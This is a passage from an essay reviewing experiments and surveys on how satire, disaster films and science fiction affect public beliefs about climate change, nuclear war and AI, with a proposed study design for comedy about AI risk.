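Only 67 per cent of the students who watched Stewart understood that he believed in global warming, and only 52 per cent of those who watched Colbert understood that Colbert did. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to misread Colbert, as in the study by LaMarre and colleagues. Students who understood Colbert averaged 7.40 on the nine-point scale, while those who thought he didn't believe in global warming averaged 6.07, slightly below the Bigfoot group. But students who were already sure about global warming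 may have assumed that Colbert agreed with them.

Brewer and McKnight also asked how often the students normally watched the two programmes. After they adjusted for politics, interest and other differences, regular viewers were no surer about global warming than anyone else, possibly because the programmes had said little about the climate in the previous months. If so, a comedy show that mentions AI risk twice a year may have no detectable effect on its regular audience, even if each joke has a small effect when it airs.

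### Ninety-seven scientists and three doubters

In May 2014 John Oliver complained on *Last Week Tonight* that television debates about climate change set one scientist against one doubter, as if scientific opinion were evenly split. He held his own "statistically representative" debate, in which the science presenter Bill Nye and 96 people in lab coats drowned out three doubters.

For *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate* (2017), Brewer and McKnight showed this segment, about four and a half minutes long, to 138 people. Another 150 people watched Oliver talk about net neutrality. This control is better than the Bigfoot one because both groups saw the same comedian and only the subject changed. About seven in ten participants were students.

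On a seven-point scale, the climate group was 0.33 points more convinced than the control group that humans are warming the planet (0.24 SD) and 0.58 points more convinced that most scientists think so (0.44 SD).

The first of these results is fragile. Brewer and McKnight left out 15 people in the climate group who gave the wrong answer when asked what Oliver thought, since they had probably not been paying attention. But the control group had no such test, so the researchers removed inattentive people from only one group. When the 15 people were included, the effect on viewers' own belief was no longer statistically significant, though the effect on what they thought scientists believed remained.

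Oliver may have changed viewers' minds by telling them how many scientists agreed. Once Brewer and McKnight adjusted for what people thought scientists believed, the segment had no remaining effect on people's own views. Some viewers could instead have assumed that scientists shared their existing opinions, but a statistical test did not support this explanation.

A comedian could not use this method to warn about human extinction from AI, because a statistically representative debate would include many AI researchers who think extinction is unlikely. The method would work better for a claim that most AI researchers accept, such as that engineers can't fully check what a modern AI system has learned.

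### Did people with little interest change more?

Participants also rated their interest in the environment and global warming from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal). The table shows the average answers that Brewer and McKnight's statistical model predicts for people at each end of that scale.

| Belief, on a seven-point scale | Interest | Control clip | Climate clip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
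| Humans are warming the planet | Lowest | 4.04 | 4.87 | +0.83 |
| Humans are warming the planet | Highest | 6.64 | 6.75 | +0.11 |
| Most scientists think so | Lowest | 4.48 | 5.87 | +1.39 |
| Most scientists think so | Highest | 6.32 | 6.43 | +0.11 |

Comedy writers would hope for this pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The difference between interested and uninterested people could be due to chance for their own belief, and was only just statistically significant for their view of scientists. Very interested people also scored so close to the top of the scale that their scores had little room to rise. Most participants were at least moderately interested, so the figures for the lowest interest come from extending a straight line to a level with few people.

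Brewer and McKnight later wrote in National Geographic's *To challenge misguided beliefs about science, try satire* that the effect was strongest among people "least interested in science". That is broader than what they had measured, which was interest in the environment. People with little interest in the environment may still be interested in other areas of science, such as astronomy.

Two other studies they describe support this idea. Ashley Anderson and Amy Becker showed people a satirical video about climate change from *The Onion*, and viewers who had been apathetic became surer that climate change was happening and was a serious problem. In a national survey, Lauren Feldman and two colleagues found that people who watched satirical programmes also paid more attention to science news, and the link was strongest among the least educated. The survey can't show which came first, but the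 *Onion* experiment is direct evidence that satire can affect people who don't care about a subject, at least if they watch it.

### Fear, vaccines and policy

According to National Geographic, Chris Skurka, Jeff Niederdeppe and Robin Nabi found that a segment from *Jimmy Kimmel Live!* made viewers see climate change as a greater risk. This is separate from whether they believe the planet is warming, which people can accept without worrying about it. Droog and Burgers' written jokes made a danger seem smaller, so humor can either raise or lower perceived risk.

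None of the experiments described so far can show whether the jokes themselves helped, because the control groups saw nothing about the climate. A serious clip with the same facts might have done as well. McKnight, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Melissa Robinson addressed this problem in a study of vaccines by comparing a segment in which Stewart talked about a measles outbreak with a version without the jokes. The funny version reduced reluctance to vaccinate, especially among people who doubted vaccine safety. The reduction was about 7 per cent among those with the strongest doubts.

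Many people with strong doubts about vaccines have read a great deal about the subject, some of it false, so they are not an uninformed audience in the sense used here. Still, the result suggests that jokes can do more than hold people's attention. They may have made the message feel less like a lecture.

Support for policy may be harder to change than belief. In *The Role of Late-Night Infotainment Comedy in Communicating Climate Change Consensus*, 159 people watched either Oliver's climate debate or his segment about giving away unwanted presents. Liberals supported climate policies more than conservatives did, whichever clip they saw. The climate clip did not affect the two groups differently on policies to limit climate change, but it may have widened the gap between them on policies to adapt to it. It also seemed to make liberals keener to take action themselves. The study was small,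 so these differences are only suggestive. Americans' views on AI risk divide less neatly by party, so comedy about it might polarize them less.

The target of a joke can also affect how much people think about it. *Using humor to engage the public on climate change* (Becker, 2019) compared two kinds of satire in an experiment with 141 people. *The Onion* ironically claimed that global warming was a hoax, while the Weather Channel made fun of both believers and deniers. People thought harder about *The Onion*'s version and raised more objections, but quickly dismissed the Weather Channel's as a joke. A viewer who objects to the claim that global warming is a hoax is agreeing with what *The Onion* meant, so the objections are not necessarily a bad sign. For AI, a sketch that mocks worried researchers and reckless executives equally might be easier to dismiss than one that takes a side.

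### Learning about net neutrality

Net neutrality is closer to AI policy than climate change is, because it involves technology companies and a regulatory dispute that few people would seek out. According to Quartz's *Fox News viewers are the least informed about net neutrality*, a University of Delaware survey found that 74 per cent of Oliver's viewers were familiar with proposed rules that would let internet providers charge websites for faster access, compared with 52 per cent of Fox News viewers. But the gap could be due to differences in who chooses to watch each.

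In January 2016 Becker and Bode tested what people learn from the programme itself, in an experiment with 296 participants that compared Oliver's coverage of net neutrality with coverage from ABC News. Participants learned as much from Oliver as from ABC, but ABC's coverage did more to make them think the issue was important.

The knowledge result agrees with the pooled studies in *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion*, but the experiment had fewer than 300 participants, so it could have missed a small difference in either direction.

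The result for importance would be discouraging for a comedian trying to draw attention to an ignored subject. AI is no longer ignored, so a programme that explains it well could still be useful even if it doesn't make AI seem more important. The experiment can't show whether viewers would remember the explanation or act on it.

### A scientist's cartoon about self-driving cars

Only one group of these studies is about AI. *Wit meets wisdom* (2025), by Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues, reports on 2,212 American adults who looked at a screenshot of a Twitter conversation in the autumn of 2020, two years before ChatGPT. In the conversation, an invented scientist, Dr Jamie Devon, posted a cartoon about AI and self-driving cars. The cartoon was about how hard it is to design AI that allows for human behaviour and error, according to Physics Today's *Humor helps convey science, study suggests*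 (2025). Two invented users replied with comments that mentioned job losses.

A computer assigned each participant one of four versions of a conversation. One contained gentle satire, another made objects behave like people, a third did both, and the control gave the same information without jokes. Participants then rated the conversation on seven-point scales, such as "not funny" to "funny". The researchers combined these ratings into a measure of mirth, the amusement a person feels whether or not they laugh aloud.

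The jokes were not very funny. The serious version already scored about 4.2 for mirth, just above the middle of the scale. Satire and humanlike objects each added 0.32 points (about 0.2 standard deviations), and the two together added 0.53 (about 0.3 standard deviations).

Participants who were more amused rated the scientist, Devon, as more likable and the conversation as a more legitimate and appropriate source of scientific information. Each extra point of mirth was associated with ratings 0.48 points higher for likability and 0.46 points higher for legitimacy, both on seven-point scales.

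Frank and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, a method that divides the effect of a message into two parts. The indirect effect runs through mirth:

indirect effect = mirth added by the joke × likability added per point of mirth

For satire, this was 0.32 × 0.48, or about +0.15 points. The direct effect is the difference between the funny and serious versions among people who were equally amused. For satire, it was −0.19. Adding the two together gives −0.04, which is the overall difference between people who saw the satire and people who saw the serious version. The same arithmetic works for the other results:

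| Rating | Version | Indirect effect, through mirth | Direct effect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likability of the scientist | Satire | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| | Humanlike objects | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| | Both | +0.25 | −0.32 | −0.07 |
| Legitimacy of the conversation | Satire | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| | Humanlike objects | +0.15 | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| | Both | +0.24 | −0.33 | −0.09 |

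On average, joking did not help Devon. The overall differences are all slightly negative, but they are all smaller than 0.1 SD, and with about 550 people per version they could all be due to chance.

Jokes that fall flat may explain the negative direct effects. If two people are equally unamused, the one who read a failed joke could easily think less of the scientist than the one who read a plain post. People who found the joke funny would offset this, so the average barely changed.

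Frank and colleagues emphasise the indirect effects and conclude that humour can improve how the public sees scientists. Physics Today made a stronger claim, that participants rated a funny post as a more legitimate source than the serious one, but the overall figures do not support it.

Even the indirect effects are uncertain, because a cheerful person, or one who likes scientists, might rate both the post's humour and Devon's likability highly. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their analysis is correlational. They also tested the reverse order, in which liking Devon makes the post seem funnier, and found almost no effect. But the four versions barely differed in how likable they made Devon seem, so the test could hardly have found a larger effect, even if liking Devon does make the post seem funnier.

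The cartoons were about self-driving cars rather than misuse or loss of control. The researchers asked people what they thought of the messenger but didn't ask whether they had become more worried about AI, so the study offers no evidence that comedy about AI changes beliefs about AI risk.

Yeo, Su and colleagues, in *The Differential Effects of Humor on Three Scientific Issues*, appear to have analysed the same 2,212 people alongside others who saw cartoons about global warming or microbes. People who found the AI conversation funnier were also more willing to like or share it, particularly if they generally enjoyed humour. That could help a joke spread, though it is much easier to say you would share a post than to share it.

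Before seeing the cartoons, participants also answered eight factual questions about each topic. The average score for AI was 4.4, slightly lower than for global warming. The published analysis looks at people's taste for humour rather than their knowledge of AI, but the data are public, so someone could check whether the cartoons worked differently on people who knew little about AI.

### When a scientist's joke sounds hostile

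Devon's satire was deliberately mild. Several of the same researchers have since tested harsher jokes, this time about enhanced geothermal systems, which draw energy from hot rock deep underground. In *Communicating about renewable energy with satire*, Freiling, Cacciatore and colleagues (2024) played nearly 800 people podcast-style clips in which a scientist used harsh satire, gentle satire or none. According to Adetola, in *Satire in Science Communication*, the harsh jokes made the message less credible, while the gentle ones did not affect its credibility. Listeners who found the message more credible were also more willing to use the information or pass it on.

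In *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*, Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025) asked 723 people what they thought of the scientist rather than the message. Listeners heard more aggression in both the gentle and the aggressive satire than in the serious clip, and those who heard more aggression trusted the scientist less. Yeo said in the University of Utah's *New Study Explores How Satirical Humor Affects Trust in Scientists* that the findings were unexpected because earlier work had linked humour with good results.

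Hostility is a plausible reason for the loss of trust, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because listeners who already distrusted scientists might have heard the jokes as more hostile. The two papers differ on whether gentle satire is safe, perhaps because a mild joke can make someone trust a scientist less without making the facts seem wrong.

Freiling told Adetola that people may expect scientists to be neutral, and that they could react differently to the same joke from a comedian. People don't generally expect Stewart or Oliver to be neutral. The risk is probably greater for an AI researcher who makes cutting jokes online about company executives, since her warnings depend on people trusting her judgement.

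### An experiment on comedy and AI risk

None of these experiments measured whether comedy makes people believe that AI is dangerous or support regulating it. Such a study would not be hard to design, because researchers have already worked out most of the methods it would need.

Suppose a comedian records a funny five-minute segment about how people could lose control of AI, a serious version with the same facts, and an equally funny segment about something else, such as airline food. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch one of the three, or to a fourth group that could choose between the AI comedy and several other entertaining videos. A week beforehand, everyone would take a quiz about AI and say how interested they were in it.

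| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| AI comedy with airline comedy | Whether the segment changes anything |
| AI comedy with the serious version | What the jokes add or take away |
| The choice group with airline comedy | The effect when people can watch something else |
| People who did badly in the quiz with people who did well | Whether comedy works better on an uninformed audience |

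Afterwards, participants would explain in their own words what could go wrong, which would show whether they had understood the risk or only the mockery of executives. They would estimate how likely that outcome is and say whether they support a specific rule, such as compulsory outside testing of new systems. The researchers could also offer a link to a news report and record who clicked. They would repeat the questions a month later.

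The study would need a lot of people. To have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, researchers need roughly

people in each group = 16 ÷ (effect in SD)²

so an effect of 0.2 SD requires 400 people per group. Brewer and McKnight had about 130 per group for Oliver's debate, enough to detect only effects of about 0.35 SD reliably. It takes four times as many people to find out whether the effect is 0.2 SD larger among the less informed half of the audience than among the better informed half. That means 1,600 people in each of the four groups, or 6,400 in all, and more if few people in the choice group pick the AI comedy. Frank and colleagues' survey, which included the people who saw cartoons on the other two topics, had 6,652.

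## Do stories about disasters change attitudes?

A comedian with five minutes can explain one way that people might lose control of AI, but a two-hour film can show the disaster happening to characters the audience has come to like. Researchers have studied the effects of disaster films since the 1980s, but those films were about nuclear war and climate change rather than AI.

### How a story persuades

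When a campaigner asks viewers to support stricter rules on AI, they know he wants to change their minds and can look for holes in his argument. They have less reason to do that during a thriller. If the story absorbs them, which is called transportation, they also have less attention left for counterarguing.

In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with conclusions that the story only implied, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also noticed fewer passages that seemed false. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction made little difference. This should worry anyone who hopes stories will inform people, because a single murder, real or invented, is almost no evidence of how dangerous psychiatric patients are.

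A viewer who identifies with a character sees events from that character's position and may share her fear. In 2008 Emily Moyer-Gusé combined these ideas in a theory of why entertainment overcomes resistance to persuasion. In her theory, viewers don't resist because they don't feel that anyone is telling them what to think. Seeing a character like themselves come to harm also makes it harder for them to believe that it could never happen to them.

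### How large is the effect?

Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled dozens of studies in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*. The correlations they reported are equivalent to effects of about 0.35 SD on beliefs and intentions, 0.39 SD on attitudes and 0.47 SD on behaviour, though only five studies measured behaviour. Stories about health seem to have smaller effects. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combined 25 studies and found an average effect of about 0.13 SD, with no clear effect for printed stories.

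*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a newer and larger analysis that covers only radio, television and film. It combines 63 experimental comparisons between people who saw or heard a story and people who got an unrelated message or nothing.

| What the experiments measured | Average effect (SD) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
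| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| How important people think an issue is | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.46 |
| What people think others do or approve of | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 |

Stories that campaigners or governments commissioned to change minds were no more persuasive than stories written as entertainment, which gives some reason to hope that an ordinary film could have an effect.

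There are three reasons to expect less from a real film about AI. In laboratories the average effect was 0.32 SD, but in field experiments, where people watched or listened in more natural conditions, it was 0.11 SD and could have been zero. Only four of the studies measured whether a story made an issue seem more important, which a film would need to do for people who don't care about AI. And more than a third of the studies were about prejudice against groups such as immigrants or people with HIV, where stories seem to work unusually well.

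The effects appear to last, though they nearly always shrank when researchers questioned the same people repeatedly. They averaged 0.27 SD straight after the story and 0.20 SD when researchers waited at least a day, and sometimes as long as two years. The experiments with a delay used different stories and people from those without one, so comparing the two averages doesn't reliably show how much the effects fade.

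It is also unclear whether a story persuades people better than a plain message with the same content. In 14 direct comparisons, stories were more persuasive by 0.23 SD on average, but the true figure could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.60. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the main strength of stories may be that more people are willing to sit through them. This remains a guess, because none of these experiments let people switch to something else, though one striking example from the history of television supports it.

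### A hundred million people watch a nuclear war

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film in which nuclear missiles hit Kansas City and the survivors in nearby Lawrence, Kansas, sicken and die. About 100 million people, more than half of American adults, watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). It was the largest audience a television film had ever had. David Craig, who wrote a book about it, says in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) that the film reached more people than news programmes about the arms race did.

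The film's makers wanted to reach what they called ordinary Americans, who might be confused about nuclear war or unaware of what it would involve. With so many viewers, they must have reached many people who did not follow arms control. The lack of choice on television helped, and weeks of public argument made the audience tens of millions larger than expected. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to building more weapons, organised viewing parties because they thought the film would bring them recruits. Supporters of nuclear deterrence predicted hysteria. Psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone, and volunteers staffed telephone hotlines for distressed viewers.

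The hotlines stayed mostly quiet. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. They found that the film had not changed people's views of nuclear war or weapons. The only surprise was that President Reagan gained some support, though the film's supporters mostly opposed his policies. A George Washington University poll, which may come from the same research, found that support for the freeze had not changed either.

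These surveys compared people questioned a few hours apart, so they could measure only the effect of the film itself that evening, and not the effect of the weeks of publicity before it. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned the same people two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and asked about more than policy. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more, felt worse about it, rated their chances of surviving it as lower and felt less able to do anything to prevent it. But they were also more likely to say that they would take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

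Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the public controversy over it, though other news about nuclear weapons that month could have contributed. The film and the controversy seem to have affected how people felt about nuclear war much more than what they wanted the government to do about it.

### Why did opinions about policy hardly move?

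One reason is that most people already thought nuclear war was a serious danger. In a poll from late 1981, three-quarters of Americans expected one within a few years. By 1982, as many as eight in ten supported a freeze in some polls. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, points out that expectations of nuclear war had peaked that year and were already falling when the film came out. The pictures may have shaken viewers without raising their estimate of the danger.

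Another reason is that the film showed what a nuclear war would do but not how to prevent one, so viewers could believe it and still support keeping nuclear weapons. Straight after the broadcast, ABC interviewed the secretary of state, George Shultz, who said that the horror of nuclear war was the reason America kept its weapons.

The publicity also removed the advantage that entertainment has in Moyer-Gusé's theory, because viewers had already heard that the film was trying to persuade them. Overpeck describes two families who appeared on the *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour*. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda and psychological warfare, while the Bartons, who supported the freeze, called it a slap in the face for complacent people. Both families thought the film opposed nuclear weapons, and neither changed its mind. But both had been active on the issue beforehand,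 so their reactions are little evidence of how uninformed viewers responded.

Most Americans are likewise already uneasy about AI, so a film about an AI catastrophe might deepen their fear without changing what they want done. AI executives could also respond as Shultz did, saying the danger is why a careful company like theirs has to stay ahead. To avoid giving them that argument, the film would have to show how someone could have prevented the disaster.

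### A new ice age by the weekend

Audiences had to buy tickets to see *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a film in which global warming shuts down the ocean currents that keep the North Atlantic warm, and much of the northern hemisphere freezes within days. Anthony Leiserowitz, a climate communication researcher now at Yale University, ran national surveys one week before the film opened, then three weeks and four months after. He published the results in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004).

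In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a later account of the study, Leiserowitz reports that 83 per cent of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of those who had not, a gap equivalent to nearly 0.4 standard deviations. Viewers also supported climate policies more and were more likely to say they would change their own behaviour. These differences remained after he adjusted for politics, age and similar traits.

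Leiserowitz concludes that films can have a social impact "at scale", but about 10 per cent of the American public saw this one. Even if it caused the whole gap, it would have raised concern across the country by

0.10 × 11 percentage points = 1.1 percentage points

and audience selection may explain some of the gap, even after his adjustments.

In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) avoided part of this problem by questioning the same people before and after the film. They approached people who had just bought tickets at a cinema in Norwich, England, and 301 completed both halves of the questionnaire. Only 5 per cent had come because they were interested in films about climate or the environment, while 74 per cent had liked the trailer. This is close to the audience comedy writers hope for, people who didn't come for the subject, although these filmgoers were already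 quite worried about climate change.

Viewers' concern rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, or about 0.2 SD. But they became slightly less likely to think they would experience climate change in their lifetimes (a fall of about 0.13 SD). In group discussions a month later, some explained this by saying they couldn't tell which parts of the film were science and which were invented, and one man said that the world could not freeze in a day. By showing such extreme climate change, the film may have made the ordinary kind seem further off.

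The filmgoers also became more worried about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which the film does not deal with. They may have felt a general unease about what people were doing to the planet, or wanted to give the researchers a respectable answer. The study had no comparison group that watched another film. When the researchers asked what had caused the sudden freeze in the film, 83 per cent correctly mentioned fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic, but only 30 per cent mentioned greenhouse gases, the part of the explanation most relevant to their own lives.

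Only eleven people came to the discussions, so they are weak evidence about how long the effect lasted. Several had found out more about what they could do or had started to recycle more. Others said their worry had soon faded as they got on with everyday life. One participant said the climate film "has only done what every film does to me". After the horror film *28 Days Later*, he had spent a month wondering how he would survive a plague of zombies.

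The film did lead some people to look for information, as the gateway hypothesis predicts. Philip Solomon Hart and Leiserowitz found that traffic to six websites about global warming was higher from 10 days before the film opened until 19 days after. Traffic is better evidence than survey answers because it records what people did, but the figures don't show whether the visitors were new to the subject. Since the rise began before the film opened, the publicity must have caused some of the interest. Two of the organisations running the sites launched their special pages only on the day of release, so they missed the first week of increased interest.

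### *Don't Look Up*

Adam McKay's *Don't Look Up* (2021) is the closest thing to a satirical disaster film about AI risk. Two astronomers discover that a comet will destroy life on Earth in six months. Television hosts treat the news as light entertainment, the president is more worried about an election, and a technology billionaire has the mission to deflect the comet cancelled so that he can mine it. McKay intended the comet to represent climate change. In a 2023 essay for *TIME*, the physicist Max Tegmark compared the film to the way people were reacting to warnings about AI.

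Netflix reported about 152 million hours of viewing for *Don't Look Up* in a single week, enough for roughly 66 million complete viewings worldwide. Much of the discussion that followed was commentary from people who already had strong views about climate change or films. Peter Kalmus, a climate scientist, wrote in *The Guardian* that the film captured the madness he saw every day, while some reviewers found it smug. Their reactions don't show whether someone who had never thought much about the climate finished the film more worried about it, or even realised that the comet was a metaphor.

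Like jokes about AI executives, the film may have lowered viewers' opinion of politicians and billionaires more than it raised their estimate of the danger. The comet would also be a poor metaphor for AI in one respect, because the astronomers can calculate when it will hit, but nobody can calculate when an AI catastrophe would happen.

### Climate stories and dystopias

Readers of climate fiction are an even more select audience than filmgoers. In 2018 Matthew Schneider-Mayerson published a survey of 161 Americans who had read at least one of 19 works in the genre. These readers were younger, more liberal and more concerned about the climate than people who had not read any. Many said the books had made the future easier to imagine, but they described mostly negative feelings, such as sadness and helplessness.

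Schneider-Mayerson and several colleagues, including Leiserowitz, later avoided the problem of audience selection by randomly assigning people to read either a short story about climate change or an unrelated one. The climate stories had small positive effects on several beliefs and attitudes immediately afterwards, but a month later the effects were no longer statistically significant. They may not have vanished completely, since a small effect soon becomes too small to detect as it fades, but a single story clearly didn't have a large, lasting effect.

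Dystopian fiction can change attitudes that its writers may not have meant to change. Calvert Jones and Celia Paris (2018) ran three experiments with material such as *The Hunger Games*, in which teenagers rebel against a cruel government. The fiction made people more willing to say that radical political action, including violence, could be justified, but it did not reduce their trust in their real government. If the same is true of stories about AI, a film in which heroes blow up a data centre could make sabotage seem more acceptable without leaving viewers better informed about the technology.

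### When the disaster happens to you

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people help to write a story about a disaster in their own lives, instead of following one about somebody else. Participants answer questions about their circumstances, and an AI system uses the answers to write an opening scene and plan how events might unfold for them. Participants then continue the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, the system suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore.

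One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. One group used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In another experiment, with 894 people, the equivalent group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read an ordinary story on the same topic, about a girl cured of cancer in the first experiment and the everyday effects of a satellite attack in the second. The other used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

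Afterwards, the researchers measured psychological closeness, which is how much a risk seems to touch a person's own life, and attitudes to policy, such as how much the government should spend. The table shows how much higher people who wrote about a personal disaster scored than each comparison group, in standard deviations (SDs). "Less familiar" means people who had rated their knowledge of the topic 1 or 2 out of 7 beforehand.

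| Topic and participants | Closeness, against the ordinary story | Closeness, against irrelevant writing | Attitudes, against the ordinary story | Attitudes, against irrelevant writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding, everyone | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Science funding, less familiar | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Science funding, more familiar | 0.16 | 0.52 | About 0 | About 0 |
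| Satellite cybersecurity, everyone | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed attitudes to satellites several times as much as attitudes to science funding. An effect of 0.67 SD would raise agreement from 50 to about 75 per cent.

Subtracting one comparison in the table from the other suggests that reading the ordinary stories made the risks feel closer by about half an SD, compared with irrelevant writing, but shifted attitudes by only about −0.06 SD for science funding and +0.13 SD for satellites. A fixed story can make a risk feel closer without changing what people want done about it, much as *The Day After* seems to have done.

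### Are unsettled opinions easier to move?

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that attitudes to satellite cybersecurity changed more because people had not yet made up their minds about it. If so, uninformed audiences may be easier to persuade.

Several of their results support this. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years. Written comments in the science study mentioned existing opinions about twice as often (13.7 per cent of comments, compared with 6.5 per cent). Political ideology explained 3.9 per cent of the variation in attitudes to science funding and 0.7 per cent for satellites. A difference of one standard deviation in how close the risk felt was associated with a difference of 0.62 standard deviations in attitudes to satellites and 0.41 in attitudes to science funding.

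All of this evidence comes from comparing two topics that differ in many other ways. The researchers also changed their questions between the experiments. For science funding, they measured attitudes with two questions, one of which asked how much people had benefited from American science over the past decade. A story about a future delay in treatment gives readers no reason to change that answer. For satellites, they asked seven questions, including how important the issue was to the person, which is similar to asking how close it feels. That overlap can't explain everything, because the satellite stories also raised support for spending by more than 0.5 SD, but it makes the gap between the two topics hard to interpret.

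Comparing people within each experiment avoids this problem, since everyone answered the same questions. In the science study, only people who knew little about the topic changed their attitudes. In the satellite study, both halves changed their attitudes. The half less familiar with the topic changed more, but the difference was statistically clear only in the comparison with irrelevant writing.

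Familiarity can't explain why attitudes changed more overall in the satellite study, because about 48 per cent of people in both studies said they knew little about the topic. Even the less familiar people in the science study changed less than the average person in the satellite study. Someone can know little about science funding and still have a firm opinion about it, perhaps based on a general view of government spending. To test whether unsettled opinions make people easier to persuade, researchers would have to measure how firmly people hold their opinions before the story begins. The data give fairly good evidence that people who know less about a topic are easier to persuade, but weaker evidence that unsettled opinions are the reason.

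A story about an AI disaster might change people's views on specific rules more than their general opinion of AI. Many people who have heard only a little about AI already think it will be bad for society, so that opinion may be hard to shift in either direction. Fewer people have probably decided what they think about a specific rule, such as compulsory outside testing of new systems.

The personal stories are also likely to have smaller effects outside the experiment. The participants were experienced online survey workers who were paid to take part, and they answered the questions immediately after writing. People who avoid the news are unlikely to spend six minutes writing about a cyberattack unless they are paid.

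Their comments are still useful to anyone writing a disaster for the screen. The most common complaint about the satellite stories was that they were implausible, and one participant found hers "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some people also focused so much on their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy behind it. About a third of the comments on what had worked described noticing how much of daily life depends on satellites, often because the participant had imagined being unable to pay by card. A film can't include every viewer's own street, but before showing the end of the world, it could show an AI system stopping card payments in an ordinary town and who might have prevented it.

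## Does science fiction change what people think of AI?

The disaster films that researchers have studied were about bombs and weather, but films have shown machines turning on people for more than half a century. In surveys, keen science fiction viewers tend to like AI more than other people do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if those films made people afraid of it.

### Fans who want more AI

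In March 2020 a University of Delaware team surveyed 1,900 American adults. Among those who often watched science fiction, 67 per cent wanted more work on developing AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who didn't watch it, according to the university's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020). The gap is equivalent to about 0.3 standard deviations. Paul Brewer, who had also run the experiments on John Oliver's climate debate, found the result "particularly fascinating" because films so often show AI in a bad light.

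Two years later, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues published a fuller analysis, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They combined three questions, about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly in favour). Less than half of the gap remained after they adjusted for age, gender, education, politics, trust in scientists, interest in technology news and other differences. The most frequent viewers scored about 0.12 points (0.13 SD) higher than people who seldom or never watched science fiction, a difference that could be due to chance.

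The researchers questioned 1,205 of the same people again six months later. If science fiction was changing minds, regular viewers' opinions should have diverged from those of other people who had started with the same opinion, but they hardly did. However, another six months of films about robots may have little effect on someone who has watched them for twenty years.

Some groups differed more than the average suggests. The table shows the support for AI that the researchers' statistical model predicts for the second survey.

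| Habits | Seldom or never watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom or never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Seldom or never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Watching science fiction made almost no difference to support for AI among people with little interest in technology (the first row). Among people who followed technology news closely, science fiction fans supported AI more than other people did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news may have made hostile film robots seem far-fetched. In a sample of 114 news stories from 2020, 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a danger. If Brewer and colleagues are right, the more alarming news of 2026 could have the opposite effect on fans.

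Fans who often talked about technology supported AI much less, possibly because frightening films are more interesting to discuss. But the table shows the extremes, and probably few people both watch science fiction and discuss technology nearly every day. These combinations of habits explained less than one per cent of the variation in people's support.

*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports a later survey of 1,035 Americans about programs that generate pictures, conducted in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Frequent science fiction viewers scored 0.39 points higher than non-viewers on support for AI art, on a scale from 0 to 4, and 0.21 points higher on the belief that AI would take artists' jobs and copy their styles. So people can like a technology and worry about it at once, and the 67 per cent who wanted more AI in 2020 may have included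 many who thought it could be dangerous.

Some participants in this survey saw a tweet from an artist who was "extremely concerned" about AI pictures. The tweet reduced support for AI art more among people who watched more science fiction.

Both surveys were correlational. The second cites Nader and colleagues (2022) as evidence that portrayals of AI in entertainment can influence people's opinions of it, but surveys of viewing habits can't show whether the viewing or the opinions came first.

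### Why would fans like AI more?

The simplest explanation is that people who like technology choose to watch films about it, which fits with the gap shrinking after adjustment. But if science fiction made people interested in technology news, adjusting for that interest could hide a real effect.

Fiction may also make AI familiar. Few people have met a humanlike robot, but most have seen one on a screen, and even a frightening film can make a machine seem normal or impressive. Or viewers may remember the friendly robots, such as Data in *Star Trek*, better than the murderous ones.

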